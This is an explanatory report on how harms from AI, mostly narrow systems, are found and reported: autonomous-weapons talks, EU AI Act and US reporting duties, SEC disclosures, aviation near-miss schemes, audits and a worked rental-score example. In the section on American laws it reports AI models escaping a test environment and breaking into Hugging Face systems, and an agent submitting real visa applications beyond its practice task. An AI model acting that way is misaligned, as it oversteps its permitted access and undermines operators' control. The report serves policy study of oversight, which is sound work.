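Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, has long argued that robots might obey the laws of war better than soldiers do. A frightened soldier may shoot at a car that fails to stop at a checkpoint, because waiting to see who is inside could be fatal. A robot has no life to protect, so its owner can program it to wait. Robots also don't act out of revenge for a friend's death. At a preparatory meeting in September 2026, Russia said more broadly that autonomous weapons had big advantages and could significantly reduce harm. Its statement, in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, included no figures.

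Soldiers may not attack an enemy who is surrendering or too badly wounded to fight. Software may struggle to recognise these conditions, which depend on context and can change in a moment. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which an autonomous weapon could attack people without a significant risk of breaking the law.

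The ICRC is less worried about attacks on objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. A warship is very unlikely to stop being a lawful target, whereas a civilian bus can become one while it carries soldiers and stop being one when they get off, possibly after the weapon has been launched. Arkin's argument is therefore easiest to accept for weapons that attack only obvious military equipment, though the Patriot shows that a machine can mistake a friendly plane for such a target.

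More accurate weapons could also do more harm in total if they make attacks cheaper. If autonomy halved the civilian deaths per attack and an army responded by attacking three times as often, civilian deaths would rise by half (0.5 × 3 = 1.5). An army might instead use the accuracy to fire fewer weapons, as Ukraine could if it needs one drone where it used to need several.

Researchers could compare Waymo's cars with human drivers only because they had data on the company's crashes and mileage. A government that believes its autonomous weapons spare civilians could support that claim by publishing comparable records. No government has done so, and both Russia's optimism and the ICRC's pessimism about these weapons remain untested in the field.

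### What governments wanted in Geneva

The main talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 parties and restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. It works by consensus, so any one party can block a decision. After 30 days of formal meetings over three years, the expert group adopted its report on 4 September 2026. The report contains a definition, proposed prohibitions and a requirement for human judgement and control. Austria complained that a few delegations had forced large changes at the last minute. An earlier draft also included a paragraph barring states from making, acquiring or transferring autonomous weapons that can't be used lawfully, but the chair removed it because some delegations objected that the word "shall" was treaty language.

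In November the parties had to decide what to do with the report. Their positions, as described in the UN transcripts and by Jurist, a legal news service, were far apart:

| Who | What they wanted | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand, Panama | Negotiations on a binding protocol | The laws of war were not written for machines that choose targets |
| ICRC | A treaty that bans autonomous weapons aimed at people and limits others to objects military by nature | Software may not recognise people the law protects |
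| United States | Voluntary norms | Preferred these to immediate treaty prohibitions |
| Russia | More discussion and no new restrictions | Existing law is enough, and each state should choose its form of human control |
| Türkiye | No binding instrument | The experts' text should create no new obligations or restrict legitimate research and industry |
| China | A mandate acceptable to everyone | Rules should develop by consensus |

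According to ABC News, the United States and Russia also hold their positions because they want fewer limits on developing these weapons.

Most governments favoured stronger rules. Edwards (2026), in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*, reports that the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 130 countries in favour of a binding instrument before the conference. During the conference, the group counted 98 that supported one or were open to negotiating it. The first figure exceeds the number of parties to the convention, so it must include countries that had no vote there.

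The conference ended early in the morning on Saturday 21 November after a long argument over wording. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes the last hours in a newsletter published by Lex International, an advocacy group that wants binding rules. At about 2:00 a.m., the draft text proposed to "negotiate" an instrument that included prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to all of those words. By 3:30 a.m., the draft used "elaborate" instead of "negotiate" and no longer mentioned prohibitions or restrictions.

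The experts will therefore work on an instrument in 2027 and 2028, but without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. The parties will decide afterwards whether the instrument should be binding. The conference's Swiss president called this a "significant step forward", while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate. Supporters of a treaty could write one elsewhere, as governments did for anti-personnel landmines in 1997. This would avoid the veto, but the United States and Russia never joined the landmine treaty and could refuse to join this one too.

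### Investigating what went wrong

A clause in the experts' draft of December 2025 would have required states to ensure "effective internal mechanisms" to investigate and report possible violations of the laws of war involving autonomous weapons, and to act on the findings. The word "internal" meant that an army could investigate itself. The clause did not require it to publish anything or to tell other countries.

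Several delegations discussed the clause in early September, in a session recorded in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Ukraine supported it and argued that the duty to investigate was not purely a domestic matter. Peru was willing to drop the word "internal", while Mozambique wanted each state to decide how its mechanism would work. According to another United Nations transcript, on 3 September the chair cut paragraph 46 to its essence "without dictating or interfering in internal matters". Judging by its number, that paragraph appears to be the same clause.

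Investigators would also need records. The July 2026 draft called for autonomous weapons to be traceable, which Britain took to mean that someone could reconstruct the data and decision logic behind a system's output. Britain suggested mentioning only explainability because the two ideas are closely related. But explainability may not be enough when a drone destroys itself in an attack. Engineers may understand how its software works in general and still be unable to find out why it attacked a particular van, unless it transmitted its data before impact.

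Even the December clause covered only possible violations of the laws of war. An honest mistake that kills allied airmen is not normally a violation, so an army could have left out both Patriot shootdowns and the near miss that came between them, when the F-16 pilot clashed with a Patriot radar.

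## What reporting laws require and what they leave out

Some makers of civilian AI are legally required to tell the authorities when their systems do harm. The broadest such requirement is in the European Union's AI Act of 2024, which covers narrow systems in many industries. The Act exempts systems used only for military purposes, and its reporting rules have yet to take effect in practice for most other narrow systems.

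### Which systems count as high-risk

The AI Act bans a few uses of AI and imposes strict duties on the systems it classifies as high-risk. Whether a system is high-risk depends on what it is used for, so even a simple program can qualify.

AI systems can enter the category by two routes. The first covers the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III. Examples in the European Commission's *AI Act* include CV-sorting software, exam scoring, credit scoring and remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from security cameras. The second, through Annex I, covers AI that is, or is a safety component of, a product that already needs an independent check before sale. Many medical devices enter this way. Software that only makes a lift more efficient does not count as a safety component unless its failure would endanger people or property.

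Cars and aircraft stay mostly outside the Act because they have their own safety laws. Machinery has also been mostly outside it since July 2026, and the delivery robots in the hypothetical city would probably count as machinery. The Commission must add equivalent requirements to the machinery rules, including on monitoring and incident reports, and these must apply by 2 August 2028.

### What makers must report, and how soon

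Under the Act, an incident is serious if an AI system causes one of these outcomes, whether directly or indirectly:

- death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

This definition is narrower than the OECD's, which covers AI incidents of any seriousness. It also leaves out near misses, such as the delivery robot that rolled at a toddler, because it covers only cases where something has already gone badly wrong.

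The duty to report falls on the provider, usually the company that developed the system and sells it under its own name. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents* (2025) gives the deadlines, which run from the day the provider becomes aware of the incident:

| What happened | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Disruption of critical infrastructure, or a widespread infringement | 2 days |
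| A death that the system may have caused | 10 days |
| Any other serious incident | 15 days |

A provider can send an incomplete report first and fill in the gaps later. It must then investigate, and under the Commission's draft guidance it must tell the authorities before altering the system in ways that could affect the analysis. A provider that fails to report can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

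Most reports go to a member state's market surveillance authority, which checks whether products on sale are safe and lawful. Others go first to the Commission's AI Office, which passes them on to the national authority. These are reports about systems built on a general-purpose model from the same company or group, with some exceptions, and about systems inside very large online platforms. Reports about two CV-sorting programs that make the same mistake could therefore go to different places. Mengesha and colleagues note that nobody has a mandate to combine or publish the reports.

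### A duty with almost nobody to perform it

Incident reporting was due to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems, and the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) enacted the delay in July 2026. The rules now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for products.

On paper, the EU AI Act's duty to report incidents has applied since August 2026. Holistic AI's *Article 113*, which reproduces the amended text, does not list the articles on incident reports and monitoring among the postponed provisions, and Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* confirms that all other start dates are unchanged. But the duty covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define which systems are high-risk do not apply yet. Until they do, it is hard to see how an authority could punish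 a company for failing to report.

High-risk systems already on the market when the Act's rules for them take effect will be exempt unless their design changes significantly, and the exemption covers new copies of the same model. A company that first sells a CV-sorting program in November 2027 could keep selling that design for years without reporting anything under the Act. Systems intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply. Software that changes often will lose the exemption sooner, though companies and regulators may disagree about which changes are significant.

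Early figures will be hard to interpret because the number of reports should rise as new systems replace exempt ones, even if AI becomes no more dangerous.

### An arrest, a tumour and a phone call

Suppose police in an EU country arrest a man because face-matching software linked him to a picture of a burglar, and release him two days later when his employer proves he was at work. Such face matching is high-risk, and a wrongful arrest may breach EU law on fundamental rights. According to Hunton's *European Commission Opens Consultation on EU AI Act Serious Incident Guidance*, the draft guidance treats a misclassification as a possible malfunction, so the maker would probably have to report the arrest within 15 days of learning of it.

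The provider might never learn of the mistake. The Act requires organisations that use high-risk systems to tell the provider about any serious incident they identify, but police forces do not have to hand over sensitive operational data. To report the mistake, the police must also recognise it as the software's. The provider could reply that its program worked as intended by finding the closest lookalike, and that the detective made the error. The guidance weakens this defence because it accepts an indirect link between the system and the harm.

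In a second case, scan-reading software marks a tumour as healthy tissue, a radiologist agrees, and the patient's cancer spreads. The guidance includes a very similar example, in which a wrong medical analysis does harm only through a later clinical decision, and classes it as a serious incident. But where an industry already has equivalent reporting rules, the AI Act requires reports only of breaches of fundamental rights. The missed tumour would therefore fall under the medical-device reporting system, where doctors have difficulty recognising an AI error as a fault. Financial firms are treated similarly, according to A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* (2025).

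The third case is the father who pays £3,000 to a swindler using a copy of his daughter's voice. Voice cloning is not on the high-risk list, so its maker doesn't have to report such frauds, however many people lose money. The Act requires companies to mark synthetic audio so that software can recognise it, and products already on sale in August 2026 had until 2 December to comply. But a parent on the phone can't hear the mark, and a criminal can choose software that doesn't add one.

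Since 2 December 2026, the Act has banned "nudify" apps, meaning AI systems intended to make intimate images of real people without their consent, along with systems that foreseeably produce such images and lack reasonable safeguards. A ban may prevent more harm than a reporting duty would, but it does not produce data on the harm that continues.

A separate EU law, the Cyber Resilience Act, covers some attacks on AI products. Since 11 September 2026 it has required makers of products with digital elements to report severe security incidents and any vulnerability that attackers are exploiting. ENISA's *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026) sets out the timetable: a warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report later. The maker of the delivery robots would have to report a hack, but the law would not apply if the robots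 ran people over because their cameras worked badly at dusk. The law also excludes cars and medical devices.

### Monitoring without a common form

Incident reports depend on somebody noticing each harm. The AI Act's post-market monitoring rules could reveal more, because they require providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse performance data for as long as people use those systems. A maker of face-matching software might record how many searches its customers run and how many matches turn out to be wrong. Dividing the second number by the first would give a harm rate, which nobody has for wrongful arrests.

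Mengesha and colleagues point out that the Act does not say how to do the analysis. The Commission was originally going to impose one template for every monitoring plan, but the 2026 amendments replaced it with guidance, due by 2 September 2027, and an optional template. The European Union says the reason is flexibility, since a hospital supplier and a recruitment company need different plans. But if one company counts searches and another counts customers, regulators will not be able to compare how often their software goes wrong.

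### American laws for the largest models

The two American state laws on AI incidents barely cover narrow systems. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026, and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act follows in 2027. SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, far more than it takes to train a face-matching program. According to Mengesha and colleagues, both laws cover only a handful of companies and only catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control over a model. Neither law requires the reports to be public.

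The threshold can be too high even for those companies. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into part of the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. California officials said the incident did not meet the state's reporting threshold, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. OpenAI did notify the EU, which has a separate reporting requirement for the most powerful general-purpose models. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that the law required the notification but may not cover similar incidents in the future.

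The federal government began making demands in October, also because of advanced models. Anthropic had disclosed that a model it was testing was told to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website, and it submitted 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. Hoefer (2026) reports in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that the White House's AI task force then said developers must disclose incidents involving their models immediately, and put a senior defence official in charge of designing a process. Three federal agencies then published voluntary practices for handling incidents during the training and testing of AI agents.

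Those practices define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and thereby compromises the limits its operator has set. They do not require harm to outsiders and have a separate category for near misses, so in this respect they are broader than the AI Act. But the definition suits systems that choose their own actions. It would not cover a scan reader that overlooks a tumour, because the system has given a wrong answer while staying within its limits.

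For narrow AI, the duty to report therefore depends mainly on the industry:

| System | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless car | Vehicle safety rules | NHTSA's crash-reporting order |
| Scan-reading software | Medical-device rules | FDA problem reports |
| Police face matching | AI Act, in practice from December 2027 | No national duty |
| CV sorting | AI Act, in practice from December 2027 | No national duty |
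| Voice cloning | No duty | No duty |

As of May 2026, Mengesha and colleagues knew of no AI-specific reporting duty anywhere else. The gaps don't correspond to the severity of the harm. A robotaxi crash that knocks over a cyclist must be reported to the federal government within five days, but no American law requires anyone to report that a facial recognition match put an innocent person in jail.

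### What companies tell their investors

American securities law applies to narrow systems that no incident-reporting law covers. Companies registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must describe their material risks in public filings, meaning those a reasonable investor would probably consider important, and they can be liable for misleading statements. Allmendinger and colleagues tested whether these filings warn of the harms that AI later causes.

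Of the 9,001 incidents in their merged database, 2,230 involved at least one registered company that had supplied or used the system. For 1,901 of these, the company had made suitable filings both before and after the incident. The researchers gathered 18,229 filings from 328 companies and had a language model label each passage about AI with the same 24 risk types used for the incidents. A human coder who checked 100 passages agreed closely with the labels (kappa 0.89). For each incident, the researchers checked whether the company had disclosed that type of risk before the harm began, and whether it afterwards disclosed the risk in its next regular filing or reported the incident separately.

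In separate incidents in November 2024, Google's chatbot Gemini told a student to die, and changes to Google's search engine cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60–80%. Alphabet, Google's parent company, had warned of the first type of risk in its filings, but it did not warn of the second either before or after the incident.

| Risk type disclosed | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
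| Before and after | 845 | 44.5% |
| Only after | 99 | 5.2% |
| Only before | 7 | 0.4% |
| Never | 950 | 50.0% |

Companies disclosed the risk type for 67% of system failures, which include errors, malfunctions and successful attacks on AI. They disclosed it for only four of the 169 incidents (2%) involving harm to society, such as disinformation or damage to the supply of news.

A company that lists many risks will match many incidents by chance. To allow for this, the researchers shuffled the risk types among each company's incidents within a year and repeated the comparison 1,000 times. Chance alone would have produced earlier disclosure for 54% of system failures and 29% of social harms. The actual figures were 62% and 1%, so chance does not explain the contrast between the two.

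Allmendinger and colleagues think companies disclose a risk when somebody can make them pay for it. A faulty car leads to recalls and lawsuits, but no single reader can sue because the quality of news has declined. Tesla, which faces an obvious financial risk from driver-assistance crashes, had already disclosed the relevant type of risk before 93% of its incidents. Amazon had done so before 8 of its 150 incidents, or about 5%. A warehouse injury may be life-changing for the worker but too small a financial loss to matter to Amazon's shareholders.

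Companies that only used an AI system also disclosed less than those that supplied it. They had named the type of risk beforehand in 24% of incidents, compared with 58% for suppliers. This gap matters because much of the harm from narrow AI happens when a shop, bank or employer uses a system it bought from someone else.

The 50% figure makes the companies' disclosure look better than it is, because one general sentence about unreliable AI can count as disclosure. Only 1% of incidents led a company to revise its warning to mention what had happened. Even with risks sorted into seven broad groups instead of 24 types, 42% of incidents were undisclosed.

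The undisclosed share fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026, but this may partly reflect longer lists of standard warnings. After the SEC issued guidance on cybersecurity in 2011, companies began to mention the risk whether or not they were especially exposed to it, and the warnings became a poorer guide to which companies would suffer a breach.

Companies reported only 33 of the 1,901 incidents, or 1.7%. Failing to report an incident is not necessarily unlawful, since a single incident may not be material to a large company. The method also reveals little about harms by smaller or private firms, as 6,771 of the 9,001 incidents involved no registered company. Securities filings leave out most AI harm and mainly show what it might cost investors.

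### The case against wider duties

The EU gave cost as a main reason for its delay. The technical standards were late, many countries had not set up their authorities, and compliance was proving more burdensome than expected. These are good reasons to postpone rules on how to design and certify a system, but weaker reasons to postpone reporting, because a company doesn't need a technical standard to know that its product has injured someone. It does need staff to investigate and fill in the forms, which is a heavier burden for a firm of ten people than for Alphabet.

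Wider duties could also overwhelm regulators with trivial reports. DLA Piper (2025) describes broad industry criticism that the AI Act leaves key terms vague or undefined. Because failing to report carries a €15 million fine, a cautious company may report anything that looks doubtful. A large volume of reports can be of little use, as with the 1.1 million that Amazon sent to NCMEC, which contained no information police could act on.

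A high reporting threshold, however, would have excluded the 16 minor collisions that led to Waymo's recall. Short reports in a standard format would suit such cases better than a full investigation of each collision. For general-purpose models, the EU already lets companies group similar incidents in one report, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

The hardest objection to answer is that reporting exposes companies to legal risk. A useful report explains what failed, when engineers found out and which safeguards fell short, and Hoefer points out that a plaintiff or prosecutor would want the same information. A company that expects to be sued therefore has reason to write as little as the law allows. According to act legal, the Commission's reply is that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. This may reassure a company about filing, but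 the facts in the report could still hurt it in court.

Keeping reports confidential would reduce that danger, and the EU's are not public. But confidentiality also prevents victims, researchers and rival manufacturers from learning from them. There is some evidence that publicity makes companies safer. A study cited by Allmendinger and colleagues found that injuries at American mines fell after operators had to include their safety records in financial filings. GovAI suggests trying limited legal protection for companies that report early and candidly. This protection would have to stop short of excusing the harm itself, or an injured person could lose a claim because the company reported it early.

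## Proposals for finding harm earlier

Most reporting laws apply only after a system has seriously hurt somebody. Several proposals are meant to find faults earlier, or at least before the same fault hurts many more people. Some copy arrangements that aviation and mining have had for years, so there is evidence of how they work in those industries.

### Confidential reports of near misses

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountaintop on its approach to Dulles Airport near Washington, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline told its own pilots but had no way of telling pilots at other airlines, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

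The Aviation Safety Reporting System opened in April 1976 to fill this gap. Pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew and mechanics can use it to report anything unsafe. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, pays for the system, but NASA runs it. The FAA's reason, quoted in AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, was that people would not trust a programme run by the agency that punishes them.

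Two analysts read each report within five working days and may phone the reporter for more detail. They then return the strip of the form that carries the reporter's name and destroy the original. If the report describes a hazard, such as a confusing taxiway sign, they send an anonymous alert to whoever can fix it, but NASA cannot order a repair.

In return for a report, the FAA will not fine a person who broke a rule or suspend their licence. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* gives the conditions:

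- The person broke the rule by mistake.
- The event involved no crime, no accident and no sign that the person is unqualified.
- The FAA has not found the person in violation in the previous five years.
- The person sent the report within ten days.

By April 2026 NASA had received more than 2.3 million reports and issued over 8,150 alerts, about one for every 280 reports. Some alerts led to simple repairs, as when Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge a painted X that pilots could miss in bad weather. It is harder to tell whether the system has made flying safer, because aircraft and training have also improved since 1976 and there is no comparable group of pilots who flew without it. NASA calls the number of accidents prevented "unknowable".

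An attempt to copy the aviation system for American railways has gone badly. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* reports that only 23 of about 800 companies joined the confidential railway scheme, which NASA also runs, and that some of those left because they thought it ineffective. Having a neutral organisation run the scheme was evidently not enough. For the aviation system, the FAA had also involved the industry early in the design.

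The people who work with a narrow AI system are the natural ones to report its errors. An Uber test driver who had to brake for a pedestrian the car ignored could have filed a report months before the crash in Tempe. A radiologist could report a tumour that the software missed, and a detective could report that a suspect identified by software turned out to have an alibi before any arrest was made. There should be many such incidents to report, since in one hospital study 82% of reported safety incidents did no harm and fewer than 1% did major harm.

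But pilots who descend too early usually find out, because they are in the plane, while a loan officer never learns that an applicant the software rejected would have repaid. The FAA's promise of leniency is also harder to copy. The FAA can make it because it controls the pilot's licence, whereas an engineer at an AI company mainly fears being sacked, a penalty no regulator can waive. The aviation model therefore suits credit scoring much less well than driving and medicine, where a trained and often licensed person watches the system.

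### An independent investigator

CSET's *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* proposes an independent agency that would look for the root cause of significant AI incidents. The obvious model is the NTSB, which investigated the Tempe crash. The NTSB cannot regulate anybody, and it lets companies and outside experts take part in its investigations. Companies have a reason to cooperate because they get access to information about the incident.

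GovAI also proposes independent investigations of serious near misses, rules on which data developers must keep, and checks that developers make the repairs they promise. Its proposals concern the most advanced models, but record-keeping matters at least as much for narrow ones. In Kimberlee Williams's case, an investigator with legal powers could have traced whoever ran the face search and looked for other innocent people whose names had been shared the same way. The same powers would help investigate the TruDi surgical system, because outsiders cannot tell whether its new algorithm contributed to the injuries.

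An investigator usually arrives after the first harm, so the benefit is in preventing a repeat. That benefit can be large when thousands of customers run the same software. But an agency designed around disasters may never open a case on a program that does a little harm to each of 10,000 people. It would need permission to investigate a cluster of small complaints the way it would investigate one large accident.

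### Reports from outside the company

Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, argue that incident reporting should cover everyone who supplies or uses an AI system, not just the developers of the largest models. Their main reason is that anyone can download an open-weight model and run it privately, so its developer may never see what goes wrong. They also propose judging risk by how independently a system acts, where people use it and which tools it controls, rather than by the computing power used to train it.

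Matias and Zhang's memo responds to New York's RAISE Act and is mostly about AI agents. Their point about suppliers and users applies just as well to narrow AI, because the shop or police force that uses a program is usually the first to see the results. The act creates an office that can add transparency requirements by regulation, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). The office must also let the public report critical safety incidents, as IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* explains, though a false face match would not count as one.

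In aviation, using several reporting channels brings in more reports and more detail. By one estimate, the FAA receives reports of 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft. Most come through one central system, but at least ten other channels contribute. Air traffic staff alone supply 7% of the reports and add details to another 7%.

Outsiders have already found faults in narrow AI that official channels missed, such as Waymos passing stopped school buses. Outside researchers could do more if companies paid them for finding harmful errors, as many already do for security holes. The Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, has published a report on such "bug bounties".

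The main weakness of open reporting is that people can report only what they can see. Williams knew she had never been to Maryland, but she didn't know that software had picked her out. An open channel also attracts complaints about slow apps and rude chatbots, which someone has to sort. Matias and Zhang add that there are no standards for reporting AI incidents or analysing them afterwards, and that New York's law gives some companies a reason to avoid reporting. They recommend making reports easier to file and documenting conflicts of interest.

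### Warning signs chosen in advance

*Artificial Canaries* (Cremer and Whittlestone, 2021) describes a way to choose early warning signs for AI. It calls these signs canaries, after the birds that coal miners used to take underground because bad air affected the birds before the men. Experts pick an event they are worried about, list the milestones on the way to it, and map which milestones depend on which others. The milestones that many others depend on become the canaries.

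If a group had met in 2017 to consider telephone fraud, its milestones might have included copying a voice from an hour of recordings, copying it from a few seconds, holding a conversation in the copied voice, and selling the software for a few dollars a month. Copying from a few seconds would have made a good canary, because few people have an hour of their speech online but many have posted a short video. Once researchers reached that milestone, banks would have had a clear reason to stop accepting a customer's voice as proof of identity.

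A canary, or early warning sign, can warn only of harms that experts have thought of, and the UCL workshop had no separate category for sexual deepfakes. It can also warn of harms that rarely occur. Stickers fooled a sign-reading program in 2018, but few criminals have used them. *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021) addresses part of this problem by proposing that governments track AI's effects on society as well as its abilities. Governments would still have to decide in advance how to respond to a warning.

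A standing council would rely on judgement instead of a fixed list. In *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* (Oman Observer, 2026), a former head of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency proposes that leaders of the main AI companies meet intelligence and security officials every week. They would discuss incidents, near misses and new capabilities, and ask what the most dangerous plausible explanation was. A classified assessment would go to one senior White House official, who could order tests or an emergency response. The proposal requires no new law or agency.

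The article supports this with warnings that people ignored before the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Challenger explosion and the Fukushima meltdown. These examples make warnings look more reliable than they are, because nobody remembers the ones that came to nothing. Suppose the council reviews 50 signals a week, or 2,600 a year, and one in 1,000 really does precede a disaster. If it recognises 80% of the real ones and wrongly picks out 5% of the others, it will raise about 132 alarms a year:

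- real: 2.6 × 0.8 ≈ 2
- false: 2,597 × 0.05 ≈ 130

This might be acceptable if each alarm leads only to another test, but not if it shuts down a product. The proposed members are also better suited to spotting some dangers than others. They might quickly recognise an AI agent that was breaking into companies, but they would be unlikely to hear that a scan reader had become less accurate in 40 hospitals. Even if they did hear, secrecy could keep the warning from reaching the hospitals.

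### Audits, exposure data and publicity

Auditors can test a system before anyone complains about it. In 2017, for the Gender Shades study, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested how well face-analysis services from three companies identified the gender of members of parliament in photographs. They chose the photographs to include similar numbers of men and women and of lighter and darker faces. All three services made most of their mistakes on darker-skinned women. The researchers sent the companies the results in December and published them, with the companies' names, in February 2018.

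A second test that August used the same photographs, which the companies had not seen. All three had released new versions, and the gap in error rates between the group each service handled worst and the group it handled best had narrowed:

| Company | Gap in May 2017 | Gap in August 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 34.4 points | 16.7 points |
| Microsoft | 20.8 points | 1.5 points |
| Face++ | 33.7 points | 3.6 points |

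Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, still misjudged 31% and 23% of the darker-skinned women. This suggests that naming the other three companies had an effect. The evidence is limited because no one tested Amazon and Kairos in 2017, and they might have improved just as much from higher error rates.

The audit was easy because any developer could use the services. An outsider cannot send test photographs to a police force's face-matching system or test patients to a hospital's sepsis model, so auditing those would need the customer's permission or a law. The three companies also fixed the fault that had embarrassed them in public, which was in guessing gender. Matching a face to a name is a different task, and guessing gender more accurately doesn't prevent a false arrest based on a wrong match.

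Publicity worked in mining too, where the evidence is better. The American mine regulator had published each mine's safety violations on its website since 2000. In 2010, after 29 miners died at a West Virginia mine, Congress required mine owners registered with the SEC to include these records in their financial reports. In *The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports*, Christensen, Floyd and colleagues (2016) compared these companies' mines with other mines before and after the change. Relative to the other mines, citations for safety violations at the companies' mines fell by 11% and injuries by 13%, while labour productivity fell by about 0.9%. The two groups had followed similar trends over the previous decade.

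Why the mines improved is less clear, since the information was already public. Christensen and colleagues suspect pressure from investors, because share prices fell by 0.41% on average when a company reported an imminent-danger order. But *Setting Materiality Thresholds for ESG Disclosures* found that the market did not react when coal companies disclosed safety incidents. Managers may instead have disliked putting their names to a bad record.

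A similar rule would do less for AI today. Inspectors visit every underground mine at least four times a year, so there was a full record to publish, and it is clear which mine a miner was injured in. AI has no such inspectors or record. Investors may also care little about many of AI's harms, which would fit Allmendinger and colleagues' finding that companies rarely disclose harms to society. The rule would work best for products such as driverless cars, which already have crash reports.

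Exposure data could supply part of the missing record. Operators would regularly report how many faces their software had searched, how many scans it had read or how many people it had scored, along with the errors they knew about. Regulators could then calculate harm rates. Much of this software already logs its results, so counting uses should take little work. Counting errors is harder, because someone has to check a sample of the results. Companies may also object that the figures reveal how much business they do.

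### One fault in a rental score

An invented case shows how quickly each proposal might work. A thousand letting agents use the same program to score people who apply for flats. It scores 20,000 applications a week and fails half of them. An update then makes it treat an empty "previous landlord" box as a sign of an eviction. Each week 420 applicants leave the box empty, many because they have been living with their parents. Half of them would have failed anyway, so the update wrongly fails 210. Letting agents notice ten of these mistakes and overrule the program, but the other 200 people lose the flats they applied for.

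For the channels that depend on reports, we assume that the third report of the same fault raises the alarm. We also assume that one in 20 agents who overrule the program files a near-miss report, and that one in 50 people who lose a flat suspects a mistake and complains, which makes four complaints a week. We assume they complain to the same places as consumers in a European Commission poll about faulty products, where 81% told the shop or service provider, 26% told the manufacturer and 10% told a government agency.

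| Proposal | Further assumption | First alarm | Flats lost by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly counts from the operator | Somebody compares full and empty boxes | Week 1 | 200 |
| Complaints to letting agents | All agents forward them to one office | Week 1 | 200 |
| Complaints to the software company | It reads them together | Week 3 | 600 |
| Confidential near-miss reports | Analysts take a week to read them | Week 7 | 1,400 |
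| Complaints to a government agency | It knows which software was involved | Week 8 | 1,600 |
| Independent investigation | It starts after a news story, and one lost flat in 5,000 makes the news | Week 25 | 5,000 |
| Yearly audit | It comes halfway through the year and tests empty boxes | Week 26 | 5,200 |
| Canary or government council | – | Never | – |

The canary misses the fault because the fault involves no new ability, and the council misses it because a rental score is not a matter of national security. Auditing after every update, instead of once a year, could have caught the fault before anyone lost a flat.

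Most complaints go to the letting agents, but without a shared office a typical agent would get one complaint about every six years and see no pattern. This is a good argument for collecting reports from everyone who uses a system, as Matias and Zhang propose. The result depends heavily on how many people suspect a mistake. If only one in 500 did, the government agency would raise the alarm in week 75 instead of week 8.

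The weekly counts can reveal a fault that nobody suspects, but only if the company looks at the right group. The overall failure rate rises only from 50% to about 51%, which could be mistaken for a normal seasonal change. Among people who leave the box empty, it rises from 50% to 100%. A company that doesn't know where the next fault will be would have to watch many such groups. If it watched 50 and set each alarm at three standard deviations from normal, chance alone would cause about seven false alarms a year.

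### Why crime is harder to find this way

Even if the rental program works perfectly, a gang could learn which forged payslips score well and sell them to applicants. Nobody who got a flat this way would complain. The landlord would find out months later, when the rent stopped, and might blame bad luck. If a forgery failed, the program would record an ordinary rejection. Near misses, which are so useful for understanding accidents, would therefore be in the data but look like any other rejection.

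An audit may not help either, because much AI crime uses software that works as its maker intended. A voice-cloning program that copies a daughter's voice flawlessly would pass any quality test. Criminals also change their methods when someone starts watching, which makes their crimes harder to detect than a fixed fault such as an empty box on a form.

Software that looks for offenders has a related problem. King and colleagues point out that developers train and test detectors of fake social media accounts on fakes already caught. The detectors may score well and still miss the cleverest fakes. Offenders can also work across several companies' services. In one experiment, copying a person's profile from one social network to another fooled more people than copying it within the same network. A company that monitors only its own site would have trouble noticing such copying between networks.

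The most promising reporters of crime are organisations that offenders have to go through, such as banks, phone companies and the makers of cloning software. Some evidence for this comes from data theft. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* cites a study which found that complaints of identity theft fell by 10.1% on average when American states required companies to report security breaches to the state's attorney general. Some states exempted encrypted data, and companies there did not report breaches even when the thieves had also taken the encryption key. States that closed this loophole received 13.1% fewer complaints about data breaches.

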